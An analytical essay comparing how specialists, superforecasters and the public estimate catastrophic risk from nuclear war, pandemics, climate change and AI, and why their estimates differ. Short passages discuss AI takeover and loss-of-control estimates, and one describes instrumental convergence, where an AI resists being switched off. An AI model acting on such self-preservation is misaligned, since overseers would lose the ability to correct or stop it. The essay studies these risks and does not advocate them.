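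They did show one difference between the groups that may matter elsewhere. The thresholds had no deadline and applied for as long as the crisis lasted. Nuclear specialists generally expected a conflict to unfold quickly, and some said that a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. Forecasters mostly expected events to move more slowly and said that such a limit would have lowered theirs. Two people who agree about where a crisis would lead can therefore give different answers to a question with a short deadline.

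### Biological disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) examines whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might help people make biological weapons. The institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

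The institute's summary of the study describes the superforecasters' results as similar but doesn't give their medians, so the gap between them and specialists in the field can't be calculated for either the baseline or the scenario with stronger AI. "Similar" could well include a twofold difference in either direction, but is unlikely to include a hundredfold one.

These specialists were also more established than the tournament's fourteen, eight of whom were graduate students. They included members of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. About 78% had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The smaller gap in this better-qualified sample would fit the idea that the tournament attracted unusually worried specialists. But the questions were different too, which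 could also explain the smaller gap.

The gap between the two groups probably depends heavily on the size of the disaster. In the tournament, the gap for engineered pathogens grew from a factor of 2.6 for the death of 1% of humanity to a factor of 100 for extinction. The 2025 study found the groups close together at 100,000 deaths, an eight-hundredth of the toll in the 1% question. Different people answered the two surveys at different times, so the figures can't be read as a single trend. But if the groups disagree mainly about the worst epidemics, a survey about 100,000 deaths can't show whether the tournament's hundredfold gap, which rests on seven answers, was due to chance.

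Biorisk specialists in the tournament were more suspicious than superforecasters on one question about bioweapons programmes but less suspicious on another. Williams reports that the specialists expected an expert panel to conclude that 10.5 countries had active programmes by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 7. But they expected 8.5% of such a panel to think the United States had one, while the superforecasters expected 30%.

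The 2025 baseline of 0.3% was out of date almost immediately. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The specialists' own conditional answers imply that they should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% some way towards 1.5%. That change is as large as the gap between specialists and superforecasters in the nuclear survey, and it comes from a single fact about AI that most participants, including superforecasters, got wrong. The specialists also gave lower estimates when they assumed new safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

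*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. The median estimate among all 77 people was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Because this median combines the groups, it doesn't show whether their estimates differed. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

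The groups did differ on a narrower question, about how many novices in a trial would complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. For novices with access to the internet and language models, the virologists' median prediction was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%, with the biosecurity specialists in between. In the trial, 5% of these novices completed the tasks. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the people who knew most about laboratory work seem to have been furthest off. Overestimating what novices can do could plausibly lead a specialist to overestimate the risk. Here it can't have made much difference, since the respondents who predicted the trial best still put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, and the median among everyone who answered again after seeing the results was 0.2%.

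### Climate change

The best-known surveys of climate specialists ask about temperature. They poll authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2021 the journal *Nature* contacted 233 IPCC authors, and 92 replied. Six in ten respondents expected the world to warm by at least 3°C by 2100. In 2024 *The Guardian* approached 843 senior IPCC authors and editors, and 380 replied. Of those 380, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming and almost half expected at least 3°C.

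Neither survey gives a probability that can be compared with the nuclear specialists' 5%. About four in five of *Nature*'s respondents expected to see "catastrophic impacts" of climate change in their lifetimes, but the question didn't specify a death toll. A heatwave that killed 50,000 people might qualify, though the tournament's threshold was 16,000 times that number. Neither newsroom put the same questions to superforecasters or to specialists in other fields, so the answers can't show whether climate scientists expect more warming than outsiders do. The temperature answers are also partly forecasts of politics, because warming by 2100 depends on how much governments and companies cut emissions.

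It is unclear who counts as a specialist in a survey about deaths from warming. Warming of 3°C could kill a tenth of humanity only through something like failed harvests, collapsing trade or war, and an atmospheric physicist may know little more about those than a superforecaster does. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of estimates for many hazards, lists scenarios with several interacting risks as one of three kinds whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

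#### The claim that climate scientists understate

Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that climate scientists are biased towards the less alarming end of what the evidence allows. They cite studies in which observed changes, including sea-level rise, exceeded the IPCC's projections, and they find overestimates less often. One of their case studies is the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 report left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its numerical range for sea-level rise because scientists couldn't yet model them well. The omission was defensible, but readers who took the top of the range as the worst case got too low a figure.

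Brysse and colleagues trace the tendency to the scientific norms of restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate tone. A scientist who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen loses more credibility than one whose forecast proves too mild, and scientists most fear seeming alarmist when their subject is politically contested.

If the thesis carried over to catastrophe, it would matter for risk budgets, because specialists would overestimate risk in some fields and underestimate it in others, and dividing every row by the same number would make the climate estimate less accurate. But it may not carry over, because the evidence concerns measurable quantities such as sea level, in assessments that many authors had to agree on, whereas the nuclear and biological figures come from individuals who answered a survey alone. A scientist who helps to write a cautious chapter might give a high number in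 private. The evidence also includes only a handful of underestimates, which is too few to establish how a whole field errs.

#### A panel from many fields

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed a broader group of more than 1,300 people from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. When they ranked risks by severity over the next ten years, extreme weather came first, followed by biodiversity loss, critical change to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation. Harmful outcomes of AI came fifth, but thirtieth in the ranking for the next two years. In a separate question about the next ten years, 40% of respondents chose the bleakest option, "global catastrophic risks looming", for the environment, compared with 18% for geopolitics and 12% for technology.

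This is almost the reverse of Ord's table, where existential catastrophe is a hundred times as likely from AI as from climate change. The two hardly conflict, because the Forum counts as a global risk anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's population, economic output or natural resources, and its respondents judged severity without estimating the probability of any death toll. Much of their concern about AI was about lost jobs and military misuse. A person could consistently rank extreme weather first on the Forum's list and still think AI the most likely cause of extinction. The overall ranking pools everyone's answers, so it can't show whether environmental specialists ranked environmental risks higher than the others did.

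### How firmly the surveys establish a gap in each field

The best evidence is for nuclear war, where two surveys that recruited participants differently both found that specialists gave much higher estimates than superforecasters. But this shows a gap only between specialists and superforecasters. The public gave higher estimates than the nuclear specialists, and specialists in other fields differed from the nuclear specialists much less than superforecasters did.

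The evidence for biology is weak because the only very large gap comes from the tournament's few biorisk specialists. The larger 2025 study found no sign of such a gap, though it covered a far smaller disaster.

No one has measured the gap for climate change. Anyone who lowers the climate estimate in a risk budget on the grounds that specialists exaggerate is relying on evidence from other fields.

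## Different communities of AI specialists and their estimates

The nuclear surveys mostly recruited people who work on nuclear policy and security. "AI expert" is a much looser label that can mean someone who designs learning algorithms, an economist who studies automation, or someone who works full-time on preventing an AI catastrophe, and these people give very different estimates. The tournament's AI medians, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, came from about thirty people, so the gap could have been much larger or smaller with a different thirty.

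### Authors of machine-learning papers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The group contacted people who had published in one of six leading venues in the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. Most respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5% for both the question with no deadline and the one with a 100-year deadline, and 10% for the one about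 humans failing to control advanced AI.

The 10% median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI of any kind. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though different people answered the two questions, because each question had over 600 respondents and the 2022 survey produced the same pair of medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16% and 19%.

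The authors' 5% is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two groups answered different questions. The authors' question included "disempowerment", which covers futures in which everyone survives but AI systems run the world. It is also doubtful that these authors are specialists in the hazard. They work on AI, but most don't study how it might kill people. Their nearest nuclear equivalents are warhead designers, whereas the nuclear surveys were aimed at people who study war and deterrence.

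Some critics think even 5% is inflated. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. It also reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If other sceptics also declined, the 15% who replied were more worried than the field as a whole.

A larger survey gives the critics only weak support, because researchers' main worries are a poor guide to the probability they give to extinction. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes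 that they are not. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of those surveyed thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, while 9% thought the opposite. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about something likelier, such as the spread of false information, which 86% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey considered a substantial or extreme concern.

AI researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so some of the increase may come from the wording. Support for a slowdown also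 doesn't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, or who worries mainly about jobs, could favour one too.

### A panel with many economists and policy researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute now gets expert opinion from a panel that it surveys repeatedly. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey. More than half were economists (60) or research staff at policy think tanks (97), and the rest were computer scientists (63) or people from industry (57).

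The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe using the same threshold as the tournament. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The panel's 5% is less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave for the same outcome and date. A likely reason is that the tournament recruited through existential-risk and effective altruism circles. Dividing the panel's figure by the superforecasters' 2022 median of 2.13% gives an own-field gap of 2.3, compared with 5.6 in the tournament. But this mixes forecasts made four years apart, and superforecasters may have changed their minds about AI since 2022. The institute's summary of the ninth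 survey doesn't include a superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, so a 2026 gap can't be calculated from it.

The experts also gave estimates for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or exceed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | No assumption about progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
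| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the estimates under slow and rapid progress differ by a factor of five, almost as much as those of AI specialists and superforecasters in the tournament. Two forecasters who agreed on how dangerous each future would be could still give answers nearly that far apart if one expected rapid progress and the other slow. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

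*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher estimates. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts thought that, if current practices continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The panel's estimate for roughly the same period was 0.3%, but the Delphi study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold, and a large enough cyberattack could cause the financial loss without killing anybody.

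### People who work on AI safety and staff at AI companies

People who work on AI safety fit the definition of a specialist best, and they give the highest estimates. A small 2021 survey asked members of this group how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was about 30%, but the question covered far more than extinction.

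The broader question probably explains part of the gap with the tournament's 3%. It would explain the whole gap only if safety researchers thought that nine out of ten of the futures it covers would leave more than 5,000 people alive. Some may think so, but that is a lot to assume.

Staff at AI companies gave more estimates in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, although Common Dreams reports that he considered the risk from present models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI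 researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

The panel gave a 2% chance to an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance to the death of everyone by 2036. Nobody can calculate a median from statements like Hubinger's, because a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to post about it after a colleague's resignation, and journalists have little reason to report it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that there is no data behind such numbers. Shendruk also quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates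 it as "by 2030", which makes the claim much more alarming.

A wider group of staff, 1,386 in all, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It contains no probabilities, and someone could sign it without thinking a catastrophe likely.

| Group | Date | Sample | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
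| People working on AI safety | 2021 | Small survey | Future drastically worse than it could have been | About 30% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | 655 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | 661 | The same, through loss of control, with no deadline | 10% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | Computer scientists, industry, economists, policy staff | Death of more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
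| AI company staff | September 2026 | A few people who chose to speak | Extinction | None (two gave at least 10%) |

### Familiarity with safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied why AI experts differ so much about existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk.

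Many participants knew little about AI safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The participants who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

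The professional groups differed in the same way. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. But the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

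Field's results also show why concern is a poor substitute for a probability. Among all participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% but often sees it estimated at 50% could reasonably hold both views.

Learning could explain the link between familiarity with AI safety ideas and concern about the risk. For example, a machine-learning researcher might read the argument for instrumental convergence, find it convincing and become more worried. Selection could explain the link equally well, if someone who is already worried reads about AI safety, applies for a fellowship and learns the terms there, while a sceptic stops after one article and never learns them. A single survey would show the same correlation either way, so to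 tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how worried people were before they encountered the ideas.

The same problem affects a finding that points the other way. Field's most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning methods. Understanding how the systems work may make people less worried, or worried people may spend their time reading other things. Grace and colleagues found that authors who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates, which could also be due to learning or selection.

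### AI specialists compared with the public

AI specialists are more worried than the public about moderate disasters. In its ninth survey, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the experts expect AI to advance much faster than the public does, which is likely one reason for the difference.

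Opinion polls suggest the opposite for the destruction of humanity. A YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it. Few people would call the machine-learning authors' 5% "somewhat likely".

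But polls with verbal answers are hard to compare with probabilities, since some respondents may choose "somewhat likely" for anything they can't rule out. The tournament's survey of the public also differs from the polls, with a median estimate of 2% for extinction through AI, slightly below the AI specialists' 3%. The evidence is too inconsistent to show which group is more worried about extinction.

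Their views on policy are closer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Professionals who deal with other dangers aren't necessarily less worried about AI than AI specialists are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

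### Automated forecasts

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophic risk generated by language models. It reports the median forecast of the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

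| Outcome | Date | Expert panel | Automated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The questions are similar to the panel's but not identical. With these models as the outsiders, AI's own-field gap for 2100 is 0.4, so the specialists appear to underestimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute defends the method partly by pointing out that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. Anyone who trusts superforecasters about 2100 because of their record on short-range questions therefore has a similar reason to trust these models, even though the models' forecasts are several times higher than those the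 superforecasters gave in 2022.

But the models' forecasts are not independent of the human estimates, because language models learn from human writing, including discussions of Ord's table, reports on the tournament and many statements by AI researchers. The automated 12.3% is very close to the 12% from the tournament's AI specialists, which might be a coincidence or might come from the models' training data. Four models trained on much the same text also provide less evidence than four separate forecasters would. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 varied considerably, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

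Some skilled forecasters have also given high figures. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A takeover is a broader outcome than the one forecast in the tournament, but the estimate shows that the tournament's superforecasters don't represent every generalist with a good forecasting record.

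### Whether AI's gap matches the nuclear and biological ones

A fair comparison between fields requires the same outcome, the same kind of outsider, and specialists with a similar relationship to their hazard. The surveys conducted since the tournament do not cover the same outcome.

| Survey | Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths, by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 10% |
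| Biological, 2025 | More than 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | "Similar" | – |
| AI, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Nuclear specialists gave five times the superforecasters' estimate, while AI specialists gave slightly less than the superforecasters did. The two questions differed too much for this to show that only nuclear specialists exaggerate. The threshold for deaths was 200,000 times higher in the nuclear question, and AI specialists could not have given five times the superforecasters' 70%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

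The tournament is still the only study that asked the same superforecasters about the same outcomes in all three fields. Its AI and nuclear gaps are nearly equal for extinction by 2100, but for catastrophe the AI gap is 5.6 and the nuclear gap is 2.0. Even the near match for extinction depends on which AI specialists took part. If the 2026 panel's median replaced theirs, the AI gap for catastrophe would be 2.3, close to the nuclear gap, and the AI gap for extinction would probably also shrink and no longer match the nuclear one. If safety researchers took their place, both AI gaps would probably be larger. None of these comparisons is close enough to establish that AI and nuclear specialists are biased to the same degree, and the evidence for biology is even weaker.

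## Who chooses to study a hazard

Few people spend a career on a danger they consider negligible, so a hazard's specialists tend to be people who already thought it likely. This selection can create a gap between their risk estimates and other people's even when nobody reasons badly.

Suppose some students all start out believing that a nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. One happens to read a persuasive paper on nuclear winter and moves to 1%. Another happens to read a good rebuttal and moves to 0.01%. Both have responded sensibly to what they read. The first decides that the subject is worth a career, and the second studies something else. A survey of specialists ten years later will include only the first student's estimate.

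*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, argues that this happens even among perfectly rational people with the same values, if they see different evidence and choose a field partly by how much they accept its premises. Its clearest example is philosophy of religion. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of specialists in that field accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. Arguments they met in their work may have convinced some of these specialists, but it is hard to believe that most of them began as atheists.

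One reader of the essay objected that, by Aumann's agreement theorem, rational people who share the same starting beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. The author replied that researchers would have to tell each other everything they believe faster than they form new beliefs. Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly moved either group, which suggests that real discussion falls far short of this. Another reader argued that physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence arrives, so it matters little who was drawn to a theory at first. That is a fair point about physics, but such evidence may never arrive for human extinction, and the initial differences could last whole careers.

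Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, documented a small example of selection. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 40–60% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares told attendees to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which may have raised their estimates, but probably not tenfold.

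Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot, so the audience's high figures seem to reflect who chose to come rather than what they had learned. The talk itself then changed some estimates. Of the 15 attendees who had known only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. A field could likewise attract worried people and then make the newcomers more worried.

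### Disputed hazards and the size of the effect

Selection can have a larger effect when people disagree more about a hazard. Suppose that people's probability estimates for two hazards both have a median of 0.1%, but that one hazard is much more disputed. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithms of these estimates (−3 for 0.1%, −2 for 1%) follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the disputed hazard and 0.5 for the other. About two-thirds of people then put the disputed hazard between 0.01% and 1%, and the other between 0.03% and 0.3%.

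Now let the most worried tenth of people enter each field. The median of the top tenth is the 95th percentile of the whole population, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre:

disputed hazard: 10^(−3 + 1.645 × 1) ≈ 4.4%

other hazard: 10^(−3 + 1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66%

The specialists' median estimate is 44 times the population's for the disputed hazard and 6.6 times for the other hazard. A risk budget based on the specialists' figures would assign the disputed hazard 87% of the combined risk, although the population as a whole considers the two hazards equally likely.

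Nobody chooses a career by so strict a cut-off, but even a mild preference can produce a noticeable gap. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the risk someone perceives doubles their chance of entering the field. The specialists' median then exceeds the population's by a factor of 10^(0.693σ²), where σ is the standard deviation and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The factor is 4.9 for the disputed hazard and 1.5 for the other.

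These calculations don't establish the disputed hazard's true probability. If it is 4%, the specialists are right and most other people's estimates are far too low.

### Testing the prediction on AI and nuclear war

AI risk is more disputed than nuclear risk. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that the 95th percentile of forecasts in the tournament was 489,000 times the 5th percentile for AI extinction and 5,760 times for nuclear extinction. Both figures are for annual risk and exclude people who answered exactly zero.

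If the forecasts were symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile would be about 700 times the median for AI and 76 times the median for nuclear war, the square roots of those ratios. The same degree of selection should then produce a much larger gap between specialists and superforecasters for AI. Yet the tournament's extinction gaps were nearly equal, at a factor of 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear war.

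However, the forecasts were far from symmetrical, which removes much of the conflict. Converting the annual figures into probabilities by 2100 shows where the extra disagreement about AI is.

| Extinction by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 1% | 37% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% |

Most of the spread in the AI estimates comes from people who gave AI catastrophe a minuscule probability. These people would be unlikely to become specialists in AI risk, so whether they say one in ten thousand or one in a million does not affect the specialists' median. Specialists would be drawn from the upper half of the estimates, where the 95th percentile is 37 times the median for AI and 40 times for nuclear weapons. Equally strong selection would therefore produce roughly equal gaps for the two risks.

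This is only a rough test, because the forecasts come from superforecasters and experts who had already chosen their fields. Nobody recorded what students in general believed before some of them became specialists. The real gaps are also far smaller than 37 or 40, so if selection caused them, the selection was much weaker than a rule that admits only the most worried tenth.

Selection might also be weaker in AI than in nuclear policy. People go into AI because the work is interesting or well paid, and many did so before its dangers attracted much attention, whereas nuclear policy is largely about preventing a war. The symmetrical version of the model produces the observed gaps if AI specialists come from the most worried 60% of people and nuclear specialists from the most worried 45%. The near-equal gaps are therefore as compatible with selection as with some other cause.

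### General pessimism and fear of one hazard

Selection could favour people who fear a particular hazard or people who expect the worst in general. Clancy (2024) argues for the second in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, using the tournament's forecasts of a catastrophe from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The third of participants most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. Advanced AI can hardly affect the chance of an asteroid strike, so the difference must have come from the forecasters themselves.

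Clancy concludes that either the specialists are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes have a reason to read about them and may become experts. Clancy sees no similar reason for people who are too optimistic to join forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Forecasters who are generally too optimistic also find out when their predictions fail, while specialists in catastrophe may spend a whole career without that correction.

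General pessimism explains the correlation across hazards better than fear of a single hazard does. People who feared only AI would rate the risk from AI high but the risk from asteroids about the same as everyone else does. Experts in other fields matched the nuclear specialists in their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, which also supports this explanation.

Clancy compares worried participants with unworried ones, and both groups could include experts and superforecasters. As a group, the experts were no more worried than the superforecasters about extinction from natural causes. Some people are clearly more pessimistic than others, but it is less clear that specialists are more likely to be pessimists. If they are, they may be pessimistic mostly about human-made dangers.

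Excessive optimists can also do well at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute found that simple rules, such as assuming that trends continue, performed well on the tournament's short-range questions, partly because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who habitually expects nothing dramatic will score well on such questions, and may apply the same habit to forecasts for 2100. Forecasters who become convinced that AI is dangerous may also leave forecasting to work on the problem, which would lower the median risk estimate among those who remain.

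The argument about feedback has some support. Karger and colleagues report that participants who took AI risk most seriously made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. A simpler explanation is that these participants expected dangerous AI to arrive late in the century, and so had no reason to make extreme near-term forecasts. If feedback corrected excessive pessimism, the most accurate forecasters should also have been the least worried, but the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk.

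Clancy accepts that experts may know of routes to catastrophe that superforecasters haven't considered, but replies that the two groups made these forecasts after exchanging arguments. This reply is least convincing for extinction through pathogens, because the organisers kept that question out of the main tournament. One participant recalled that, even on the questions people did discuss, most of the others' notes took effort to read and replies often took more than a week.

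A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that selection could also work through personality. Experts who gave up dozens of hours to debate catastrophic risks with strangers may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, whereas superforecasters had joined tournaments before. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated subjects, who would give up as much time as the experts did. Including these academics would help separate the effect of studying a hazard from the effect of volunteering for such a tournament.

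#### A measure that separates the two

Researchers can use survey answers to separate a person's general worry from their worry about one hazard. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991), asked people in Colorado and New Mexico to rate from 1 to 10 how critical it was for the government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste and from six other hazards: saccharin, nuclear energy, downhill skiing, genetic engineering, handguns and coal energy. Subtracting a person's average rating for the six other hazards from their rating for radioactive waste measures how much waste worries them in particular.

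| Group | Score for radioactive waste | Score minus average for six other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation | 9.23 | 3.28 |
| General public | 8.45 | 3.25 |
| Members of business associations | 7.73 | 3.11 |
| Scientists | 7.66 | 2.55 |

On the raw scores, Sierra Club members were 1.5 points more worried about radioactive waste than business people were. After the subtraction, the difference was less than 0.2 points. The extra worry among people who had chosen to join an environmental organisation was therefore mostly about hazards in general, much as Clancy would expect. But most of the gap between the scientists and the public remained after the subtraction, so the scientists were less worried about radioactive waste in particular.

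The measure is imperfect because Sierra Club members were already close to the top of the scale, which limited how far their score for waste could rise above their scores for other hazards. Nuclear energy was also one of the six comparison hazards, so the subtraction removed some of the worry it was meant to isolate. But every participant in the tournament was asked about both AI and nuclear weapons, and a similar subtraction, done on logarithms, would show how much AI specialists worry about AI in particular.

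### Money, status and jobs

Incentives could raise specialists' estimates after they have entered a field. A research centre that studies engineered pandemics will find it easier to raise money if donors think such pandemics likely, and a researcher who concludes that the risk is negligible undermines the case for their own job. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that reputation is also a problem, because outsiders can't observe expertise directly and so judge it by signs such as citations, a professional manner, confidence and how difficult the work looks. Researchers can improve these signs without becoming better at research. Sounding confident is especially safe in a field where no result is likely to prove anyone wrong.

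The argument that incentives lead specialists to exaggerate is easy to reverse. AI developers gain money and prestige if people consider their products safe, so one could argue that the people who know most about AI have an incentive to play down its dangers. The same reasoning applies to reactor builders and chemical companies. Even people who study a danger can face pressure to understate it, as Brysse and colleagues argued about climate scientists. Incentives probably affect what specialists say, but the direction depends on who employs them. Answers to a confidential survey may be less affected than statements to donors or journalists.

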